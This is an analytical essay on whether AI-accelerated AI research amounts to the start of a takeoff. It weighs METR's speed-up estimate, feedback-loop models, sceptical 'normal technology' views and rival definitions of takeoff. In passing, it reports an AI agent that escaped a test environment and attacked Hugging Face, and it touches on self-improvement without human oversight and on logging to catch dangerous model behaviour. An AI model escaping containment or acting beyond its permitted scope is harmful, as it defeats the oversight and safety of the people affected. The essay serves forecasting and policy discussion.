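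Not everyone who accepts that AI research is accelerating goes as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many of the November converts were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Mowshowitz is right, the swing in November was large more because people's forecasts had been far behind than because METR had discovered a lot.

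### Whether the speed-up compounds

The step from one doubling to continued compounding is the weakest part of the case because of the diminishing returns that Cotra herself points out. In Jones's model, algorithms can keep improving 2.5 times as fast as before only if research effort also grows 2.5 times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's staff and chips each triple every year. Research effort used to triple every year too, but would now have to grow nearly 16-fold. If AI supplies the whole difference through labour, and labour and compute count equally, the labour uplift has to grow 27-fold a year, or double about every two and a half months, just to hold the new pace. Staff could therefore report a much larger uplift every quarter without progress accelerating further.

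People who think takeoff has begun reply that uplift does appear to be growing very steeply. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have multiplied research speed by more than the point before it. But they infer this pattern largely from the speed-up itself. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration is the gain from reasoning models arriving a year late, the inferred rise in uplift is mostly an illusion, leaving much less to extrapolate.

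Linch puts the burden of proof on the doubters. AI already helps this much with AI research without being generally intelligent, and he sees no strong reason to think that the research will not speed up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which supports him, although outsiders cannot check its analysis. I find this persuasive about the next few months but much less so about a long runaway, because the compute bottlenecks that Davidson considers most plausible would appear later.

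A second reply drops the claim that progress is compounding. Linch argues that even if the doubling was a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project's simplest method assumes only that the recent pace continues, and it forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Most of the objections above don't apply to these forecasts, but the forecasts only support the view that powerful AI will arrive soon, which someone could accept while denying that progress feeds on itself. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway, and he does not think people could handle that.

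## The view that AI speeds up research without a runaway

Other observers agree that AI already speeds up AI research but think this feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, argued this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) in September, more than five weeks before METR's report. He expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

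### A loop 5 to 10 times too weak

Naam judges the loop's strength using the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Reaching the model's threshold for a runaway, an f of 1, requires research productivity to rise about 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to reach that threshold has an f of 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.5% to 3% per point.

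| | Gain in research productivity per index point | f | Eventual pace compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.5% to 3% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | about 0.6 | A little over 2 times |
| Threshold | 15% | 1 | Keeps rising |

If each point raises productivity by 1.5% to 3%, as Naam estimates, the 16 points behind the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic engineers reported would have made them only 27% to 60% more productive. OpenAI data fit the upper end of that range. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) grew 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold.

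The true gain probably lies between the engineers' figure and a count of experiments. The count is probably too low because AI may also help researchers choose better experiments, and because the supply of chips limits how many they can run, however fast they write the code.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain, which doesn't rely on surveys. Older work on the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that making a model one point better is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies of it. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the overall research gain is roughly that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI models. If that share is a tenth, the gain is 1.5% to 3% per point, the same as Naam's range. For the gain to reach 15%, the share would have to be between half and all of the budget.

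No company has published this share, but it's changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the fraction of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been below 1% at the start of the year. The fraction can't keep growing at that rate, but an estimate of the loop's strength that was right in the spring could be badly wrong by the autumn.

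The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that r, the returns to research, is 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every part of training and puts software progress at tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% a point to about 7%. The engineers' 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining loop, but Naam's range would still be too low by a factor of about 2.5 to 5. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold in the period Ho's estimate covers, which would bring r back down.

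So if AI has helped researchers as little as Naam thinks, the conclusion that the loop is too weak is fairly secure. If it has helped as much as the engineers think, the conclusion depends on which estimate of software progress one uses.

### Diminishing returns

Naam argues more broadly that improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step, and that these would remain even if AI systems did all the research. In the OpenAI figures, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments. If research input generally responded that weakly to AI labour, a runaway after full automation would require r to be above roughly 10, instead of above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI software was 1 to 4.

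But tokens are a poor measure of labour, because a model uses more of them when it thinks longer about the same question, and researchers who can get them cheaply will use many on tasks of little value. People also still had to decide which experiments to run, so part of the shortfall may come from a human bottleneck that full automation would remove. Thomas Kwa gives a more favourable estimate in one of METR's *Notes* from July. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argues that this plausibly means coding agents more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Even if he is right, most of the extra code did not lead to extra research.

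Naam also finds that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For training, this follows almost directly from how progress is measured. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, multiplying effective compute by 10 adds about 15 points to a model's score, so gaining a steady 15 points a year requires tenfold growth in effective compute every year. For research effort, the evidence comes from economics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Garicano and Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

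The fact that progress takes increasing effort is not enough to determine whether there will be a runaway. In Jones's model, steady progress takes exponentially growing effort whenever ideas get harder to find, whether r is above or below 1.

Naam's evidence about large groups of AI agents is more damaging to forecasts of a runaway. It concerns λ, the gain from adding researchers at any one moment. In the experiments he reviews, running many agents in parallel solves a set of problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and the gains may stop altogether. He extrapolates these results to a billion agents and finds gains orders of magnitude smaller than those in models that predict an explosion. If copies of one AI model duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, λ is lower for AI systems than for people, and estimates of r from the history of human research are too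 high.

Naam concedes that there are fewer experiments to go on than he would like, and that whether groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs is the harder question. In at least one striking case on the other side, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and observers widely credit a large group of agents. We don't know how one agent would have done with the same computing power, so the case can't settle how well agents work in parallel, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that large groups add little on hard problems. Better software can also produce a better model as well as more copies, and Naam's findings about numbers of agents don't apply to that part of the loop.

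*Lossy self-improvement* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes a similar effect across the whole development process. It predicts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but that friction will grow as companies add computing power and agents, with more repeated and wasted work. It borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder the more scientists understand about intelligence.

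### Bottlenecks in the economic models

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham set out the main lessons of the economic model in another of METR's *Notes* in July. In the full paper, the loop's strength is the product of three links: how much software improves with research effort, how much capability improves with software, and how much research effort increases with capability. Because the links multiply, a shortage that weakens any one weakens the whole loop.

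The first possible shortage is of human judgement. If AI agents can do most of the research but can't choose well what to work on, human judgement limits progress, and each additional agent adds less. The second is of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu explain that sceptics expect a lack of chips to hold up extra AI labour.

Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering training text seems to be a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so the shortage might ease as the systems improve.

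Training compute may be the most serious limit for a software-only singularity. By one estimate in the paper, better algorithms for pretraining cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year for the largest ones. Algorithms have apparently improved mostly in ways that pay off at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

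C = min(A, T)·T

Suppose that compute (T) stays at 100 while algorithms (A) improve. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. In that case, AI researchers could make major discoveries and still have to wait for hardware. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but nobody knows by how much, because developers have always added compute while improving their algorithms.

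The time each trip around the loop takes also limits growth. In models where capability becomes infinite after a finite time, each trip has to take less time than the last, as in Eth and Davidson's example of shrinking training runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time per trip has to fall rapidly towards zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, capability never becomes infinite at a fixed date, but growth can still be faster than exponential, which may not reassure anyone trying to prepare.

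Burtsev (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is the gain in research productivity that comes back through the self-improvement loop, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1. Adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing which side of 1 the system is on, so progress can be fast even below the threshold. A system can also cross the threshold before the acceleration is large enough to notice, and drop back below it later as research gets harder.

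Burtsev's model also gives a reason to think that estimates based on one company are too low. Companies copy each other's ideas, hire each other's staff and sometimes use the same tools. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains a further 0.5 from the other's improvements, neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Naam's token figures come from OpenAI and the engineers' fourfold speed-up from Anthropic, and neither measures how much a company gains from its rivals.

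### What METR's report changes

One of Naam's arguments in September was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up contradicts this. Sceptics can still doubt the size of the speed-up, but they can no longer rely much on the claim that there is none, and Garicano and Imas don't try to.

METR's findings also cast doubt on Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's central figures imply an f of about 0.4 if the effect has levelled off, and Cotra's two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress implies 0.5 to 0.67. At these values of f, the loop would have to be 1.5 to 2.5 times stronger.

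Naam's range fits only the low end of METR's, where AI multiplies the pace by about 1.2. AI's contribution would be smaller than METR guessed, and Naam's range easier to defend, if Tadepalli is right about experiment chips, nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, or Naam is right about benchmarks.

Most of Naam's other premises still hold. METR's finding that the most important parts of model training still depend on people supports his point that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. His claim that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion is a logical one, and METR didn't measure f. Mowshowitz reads the report as finding no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress accelerating further, but diminishing returns could still be large. Unless Anthropic's staff greatly overestimate their own twelvefold speed-up, most of it isn't translating into faster improvement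 in the models.

Naam had also relied on Anthropic's report that more powerful AI was key to *maintaining* the pace of progress. METR's result suggests that AI has since done more than that. Both could be true if AI first raised the pace and now has to keep improving to hold it there, as Cotra also argues. In October, before METR's report, Naam predicted what newly released Anthropic data would show and set out what would change his mind. He says he updates his conclusions as the data change, and an f of 0.4 or more would be a large change.

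### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel published on November 27, after METR's report, Ege Erdil said they differed mainly in how much each believed in a software-only singularity. He means one in which real-world data, as well as chips, stays roughly fixed. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fizzling out, and would deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks the evidence isn't strong enough for more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

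A gap like this can come from disagreement about how soon AI will fully automate AI research, or about how likely an explosion is once it has. For Kokotajlo's figure to exceed 50%, full automation in time and an explosion after it both have to be likely. For example, if he gave full automation in time an 80% chance, he would need to put the chance that an explosion follows at 63% or more.

Erdil attributes the disagreement to the strength of the software loop. He doubts that better AI systems could keep getting so much more out of the same chips and data, so his doubt would remain even if Kokotajlo were right about how quickly research becomes automated. Timing alone could in principle produce Erdil's figure, however. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop by itself could sustain accelerating progress. Someone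 who accepts that estimate and puts the chance of full automation within three years at 20% to 40% ends up at 10% to 20%.

According to Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so Erdil sees a 50% chance of it by then. If an explosion within three years would bring full automation, that scenario accounts for 10 to 20 percentage points of the 50%, and later or slower routes account for the other 30 to 40. Erdil can therefore expect AI to transform the economy within a couple of decades without expecting a runaway.

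In practice, Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer than their probabilities suggest. Patel had expected a debate but found much more agreement. Both think that the gap between their odds is not huge, that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. Their forecasts for 2027 differ more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI systems that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

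## The view that AI is a normal technology

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI research will run away, but both treat that as the main question. Other observers think it matters much less, because AI changes the world only when people put it to use, and they do that slowly. Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, predicting that the large economic and social effects of AI would take decades. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will adapt to AI and stay in control of it, as they did with electricity and the internet. They reject scenarios of a fast takeoff.

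### Three stages with different speed limits

Most discussion of a takeoff is about what Kapoor and Narayanan call invention, the development of new methods that make AI systems more capable. They use "innovation" to mean turning those methods into products, such as a code editor that uses a language model. Adoption comes last, when people and firms start using the products and reorganize their work around them. METR's finding about Anthropic is only about invention.

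Their next premise is that AI products for real-world tasks have to learn much of their job through real-world use. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better software produced better data, which in turn improved the software. This process took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand road testing with each new version. Booking travel is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still expensive enough to keep AI agents from learning it freely by trial and error. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, and many of them hesitate to share data with AI companies. A product may therefore have to learn the same job again in each industry, or even in each firm.

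The last premise is that institutions change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Kapoor and Narayanan see the same gap between availability and use in generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

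If the premises hold, faster research only slightly shortens the time a new capability takes to have its full economic effect. Suppose a capability takes 4 years to invent, 4 more to turn into good products and 22 to spread through the economy. If AI halves the first stage, the full effect arrives after 28 years instead of 30, and if invention becomes instant, after 26. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan could write that their argument applies even if progress in methods speeds up arbitrarily. The argument assumes that better AI does not speed up the two later stages.

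Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that progress in methods will speed up so much, because AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. They cite an analysis of 241 subjects by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Automated research could add more papers without adding many new ideas. But Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as a side argument, and they accept that recursive self-improvement might bring unbounded speed-ups in methods.

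### The tests that Cotra and Narayanan discussed

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, from the same month as the essay, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would distinguish their views. Narayanan thought the claim that there is a speed limit was too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question, but could still be tested with some human judgement.

Narayanan agreed that it would count against his view if a model trained on games, code and simulations could then handle open-ended tasks in the real world. He would be most convinced by a real-world skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that did such things reliably would also convince him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Cotra then asked about a general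 assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send email and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said that would be a big shift. Whether the assistants on sale in late 2026 pass this test depends on their reliability, which demonstrations do not show.

For her last test, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing internal records from AI companies in which AI systems rapidly gained the status of team leaders, made procurement decisions and moved significant sums of money. He replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

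Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, which suggests a good deal of deference to AI, at least in research. But leading a research task is different from controlling a budget, and the most important parts of model training still depend on people. The test seems closer to being met than Narayanan expected in 2025, but only in one department of one company.

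Cotra said she hoped that AI systems would need billions of examples to learn each job, because harms would then appear first in small forms and society could practise dealing with them. But she thought it plausible that a few advances in general learning ability would make most of those examples unnecessary.

### What Narayanan argued in 2026

At a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI was a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. He defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

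Narayanan went into more detail in September, some weeks before METR's report, when he commented on Anthropic's chart of how far it had automated its research. He saw no sign in the chart that an intelligence explosion was close. He argued that a company can hand a task to AI without automating it, and can automate tasks without automating the process they belong to. Even an automated process may not speed up progress, he said, and progress can speed up without recursive self-improvement or an explosion. If the central estimate in METR's report is right, AI's help with research tasks has made Anthropic's models improve faster, but it remains open whether this will lead to recursive self-improvement or an explosion.

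Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies and teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. But the example also weakens his case, because those companies changed how they write code in about a year rather than over decades. Software firms are unusually quick adopters, so their speed is weak evidence about hospitals or courts, though it is stronger evidence about AI companies, which are software firms themselves.

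He also warned of a paradox in which individual scientists produce more while their field as a whole progresses more slowly by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models may have similar ideas. Narayanan adds that people can count output as it happens but recognize real progress only in retrospect. This is a fair warning about relying on a capabilities index, though it applies less well to AI than to physics, since users soon find out whether a new model can do things the old one couldn't. If narrower ideas kept researchers from finding new methods, the loss would probably become apparent only years later.

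His last argument is that people will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, because the work between the tasks is hard to write down. If people must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, researchers become only ten times as productive, which is about the uplift that Cotra thinks Anthropic's staff already have. A human bottleneck is therefore compatible with very fast progress, and the limit rises if the human share keeps shrinking. Narayanan's argument rules out a long acceleration only if that share stops shrinking while it is still fairly large.

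### Salvaggio on the "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) responds to METR's report by asking which "self" is improving. He points out that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. He accepts that the gains are real but does not accept that they extend to everything a model would need to improve itself.

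Any loop of this kind needs a signal that separates better from worse in place of human judgement. Someone has to choose that signal and replace it when it stops being informative. Salvaggio doubts that models can yet do this for every part of their own development. He also expects copies of one model to converge on the same choices, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

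His evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents designed experiments, ran them and evaluated the results, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. Narayanan, whose group reported similar limits in what appears to be the same study, chose not to rely on them because later models might soon overcome them. His caution seems right, since the results concern particular models at a time of rapid change.

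The objection is strong against the idea of a closed loop that needs no people, but much weaker against the claim that progress is compounding, because feedback can be strong while people still choose the goals.

The same question about the "self" applies more strongly to labour and capital. When revenue from better models pays for more staff and chips, the "self" that improves is a company together with its suppliers and financiers. People can interrupt that loop at many points, for example by refusing to lend.

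### How the position fares against the replies

Cotra's main reply is that AI research may need little contact with the outside world. It happens on computers, most mistakes have minor consequences, and programs can check many of the results. In Kapoor and Narayanan's own comparison, it looks more like chess than driving. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly for AI and hardware research, and would put off building good products until more capable systems made them easy to build. The outside world would then see modest effects for a while, then suddenly large ones. Narayanan agreed that some executives had described such a strategy, but thought companies had been forced into more product work than they wanted, and that much of the learning has to come from deployment. METR's result supports Cotra on this point because it suggests that using AI inside a company can speed up invention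 considerably, but it does not show that the resulting models can do other jobs without further learning.

AI agents may also be able to skip learning on the job. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) suggests that developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. This would remove one of the speed limits, because customers would not have to put up with a half-trained agent's mistakes. Developers would still have to get the recordings from organizations that guard their data, and recordings of routine work contain few rare cases of the kind that make driving hard.

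Another reply is that AI systems in 2026 did things that sceptics had thought distant. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that AI had a modest effect on real software engineering. Narayanan also told Cotra he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues criticized Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. Google had not released the code or the prompt, which was thousands of lines long. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

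These concessions hurt the position less than they might seem to, because it never depended on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had drawn new readers to their essay. But they had also counted unreliability among the barriers to adoption, so more reliable agents should spread faster. That weakens their forecast that AI will take decades to spread, especially in office work where mistakes are easy to undo.

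The position is weakest on safety. Cotra pointed out that AI cannot replace every job until the most cautious adopters use it, while a catastrophe needs only one reckless or malicious adopter. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agreed in May 2026, writing that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organizational adoption. Their case for safety depends instead on whether defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do, and the history of electricity does not help to answer that. The 2025 essay also attributed AI's risks mainly to deployment, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment during development.

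The view's claim about the economy holds up best. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster improvement in models from their slow adoption by society, and suggests that better capabilities will probably remove fewer of the barriers to adoption than people assume. Nothing in METR's report contradicts this. Doctors, regulators and courts will not move twice as fast because Anthropic does, so a forecast of mass unemployment within months of a laboratory result needs a separate argument.

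The claim has changed, however. In 2025 it was meant to hold however fast methods improved, although Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that recursive self-improvement might cause some discontinuities. Narayanan's "unless and until" in 2026 makes it depend partly on whether the self-improvement loop runs away, a question on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. This has shaped the policies Narayanan supports. He told Cotra in 2025 that he would support transparency measures to reveal whether companies were applying AI mainly to their own research. In September 2026 he argued that regulating fully closed-loop self-improvement, with no effective human oversight, was more important and tractable than limiting computing power.

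## Different definitions of the start of takeoff

Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, which leaves open how anyone would tell that one had. People use very different tests. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 28 works published since 1965 and finds that only one writer used most of the terms.

The terms that did catch on cause more confusion, because people use them with different meanings. *Monday AI Radar 12*, a newsletter issue from February 2026, said the intelligence explosion had already begun, on the grounds that AI was meaningfully speeding up its own development. More than six months later, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* still described an explosion as something that could happen. GovAI, an AI policy research group, uses the term to mean years of progress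 within months or less, so both statements can be true. "Fast takeoff" is also used inconsistently. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, daveshap gives its original meaning as a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or hours, then applies the phrase to a rise over about three years.

### What could count as the start

The weakest test is whether AI contributes measurably to AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, and according to GovAI, OpenAI's systems now routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues from this kind of evidence that a crude form of recursive improvement is already happening. AI companies buy thousands of simulated work environments, where models practise tasks designed by human experts, and AI agents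 increasingly help to build those environments. This test is too easy to pass, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades and nobody called that a takeoff.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whom Cunningham quotes, sets somewhat stricter conditions. His "prosaic" recursive self-improvement requires a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity, and his "maximalist" kind requires an AI system that can design its own successor without people. Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" only for the maximalist kind, and said in June that it had not yet reached it.

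Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which ties safety measures to capability thresholds, has the most carefully drafted test. The company crosses the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires that Anthropic "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, relative to both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

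Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 9-fold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. By the same arithmetic, METR's measured speed-up of 1.9 would mean 65-fold growth, and a speed-up of 1.3 would mean 17-fold growth.

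Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found the wording unclear, but careful readers can still disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's results as showing that it already has. The word "plausible" sets a low bar for showing that AI is the cause, and "expect" lets Anthropic cross the threshold on a forecast. The baseline, however, is strict because it is Anthropic's fastest sustained earlier progress, whereas METR's baseline was an average that included a slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress was well above that average, the company could be moving at 1.9 times the average and still be far from doubling its best earlier rate.

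### Replacing the researchers

Other tests ask what would happen if the people left. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. Farm machines multiply what farmers grow, but with no farmers the machines would just stand there. She defines three milestones by how that loss shrinks:

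- **Adequacy** is the first time machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people, however slowly.
- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the people would speed things up. Computer chess has reached it, since anyone who wants to win the most games per dollar should leave the human out.

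Her own definition of "full automation" of AI research falls between parity and supremacy. It is met if the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the number arbitrary, but notes that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Definitions also change within a single group. According to Cunningham, the AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" of April 2025 only had to match the best human researcher while being faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. By December it had to be 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as there were human researchers.

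In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had not reached adequacy, because giant teams of agents working alone would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked to learn that the milestone had passed, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years, and no company would hand its research to AI just to find out.

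METR's central figures give a rough idea of how far off parity is. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and would move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, removing AI would cut progress by 40%. Parity would require agents working alone to sustain more than 60% of today's pace. That seems well out of reach for now, since the most important parts of model training still depend on people.

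### Acceleration that sustains itself, or that reaches the outside world

A stricter test is based on the strength of the feedback, with takeoff starting when f reaches 1. People who use this test can still mean different feedback loops. Davidson asks whether AI's improvement of itself would accelerate with computing power held fixed. In an economic model that he published in 2026 with Basil Halperin and others, which Cunningham quotes, growth is explosive when technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. Because revenue pays for chips, a company could pass the combined test while failing the software-only one.

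The remaining tests measure progress outside the AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI would first improve itself for some months and then deliver centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think that the feedback loop also requires automated factories and chip production, so the same change would take years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of catastrophic risk expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to prevent stagnation.

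In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Cunningham lists similar economic thresholds from William Nordhaus, who drew the line at 20% a year, and Davidson, who drew it at 30% in 2021.

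Christiano designed his criterion to separate slow takeoffs from fast ones, not to date the start, and it can give odd answers even when used as intended. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could improve steadily for years while its share of the economy was still too small to affect total output. Suppose that AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows by a constant factor each year, while everything else grows by 3%. If AI triples every year, the first four-year doubling of total output ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year one ends, and the takeoff counts as fast, although AI grows smoothly in both cases.

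### The tests applied to November 2026

| Test | November 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes measurably to AI research | Met | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, by the company's estimate |
| Progress at double the pre-AI rate, plausibly because of AI | Unknown, but close | METR's central estimate is about double, with 1.3 and 3 times both credible, and its baseline differs from Anthropic's |
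| Adequacy: AI research continues at some pace without people | Unknown | No company has tried it |
| Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Not met | The most important parts of model training depend on people |
| Full automation: losing the people would cost under 25% of the pace | Not met | This is harder than parity |
| Supremacy: losing the people would help | Not met | This is harder still |
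| Acceleration sustains itself | Unknown | METR did not measure the feedback, and most estimates put it below the threshold |
| Physical technology advances many times faster | Not met | Such a jump in fields from batteries to spacecraft would be hard to miss |
| World output doubles in four years | Not met | Growth would have to be about six times as fast |

Someone who accepts every row of this table can truthfully say that takeoff has or has not begun, depending on the definition. Cotra comes close to saying both. She thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and seven months earlier she thought AI could not keep AI research going without people. These claims are compatible because AI can double the pace of a team that it could not replace.

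The definitions in the table also differ in their consequences. If Anthropic decides that it has met its doubling test, the policy calls for demanding measures, including keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for dangerous behaviour by employees and models. So even the choice of baseline can affect how closely a company watches its systems. By contrast, nothing in particular happens when AI research reaches adequacy.

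### Why there is no first day

Most of these tests set a threshold on something that changes gradually. AI's share of research work rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months, and no percentage in between naturally marks the point when AI started to contribute. Anthropic and Cotra each chose a number, but someone who chooses a different one has not made a mistake.

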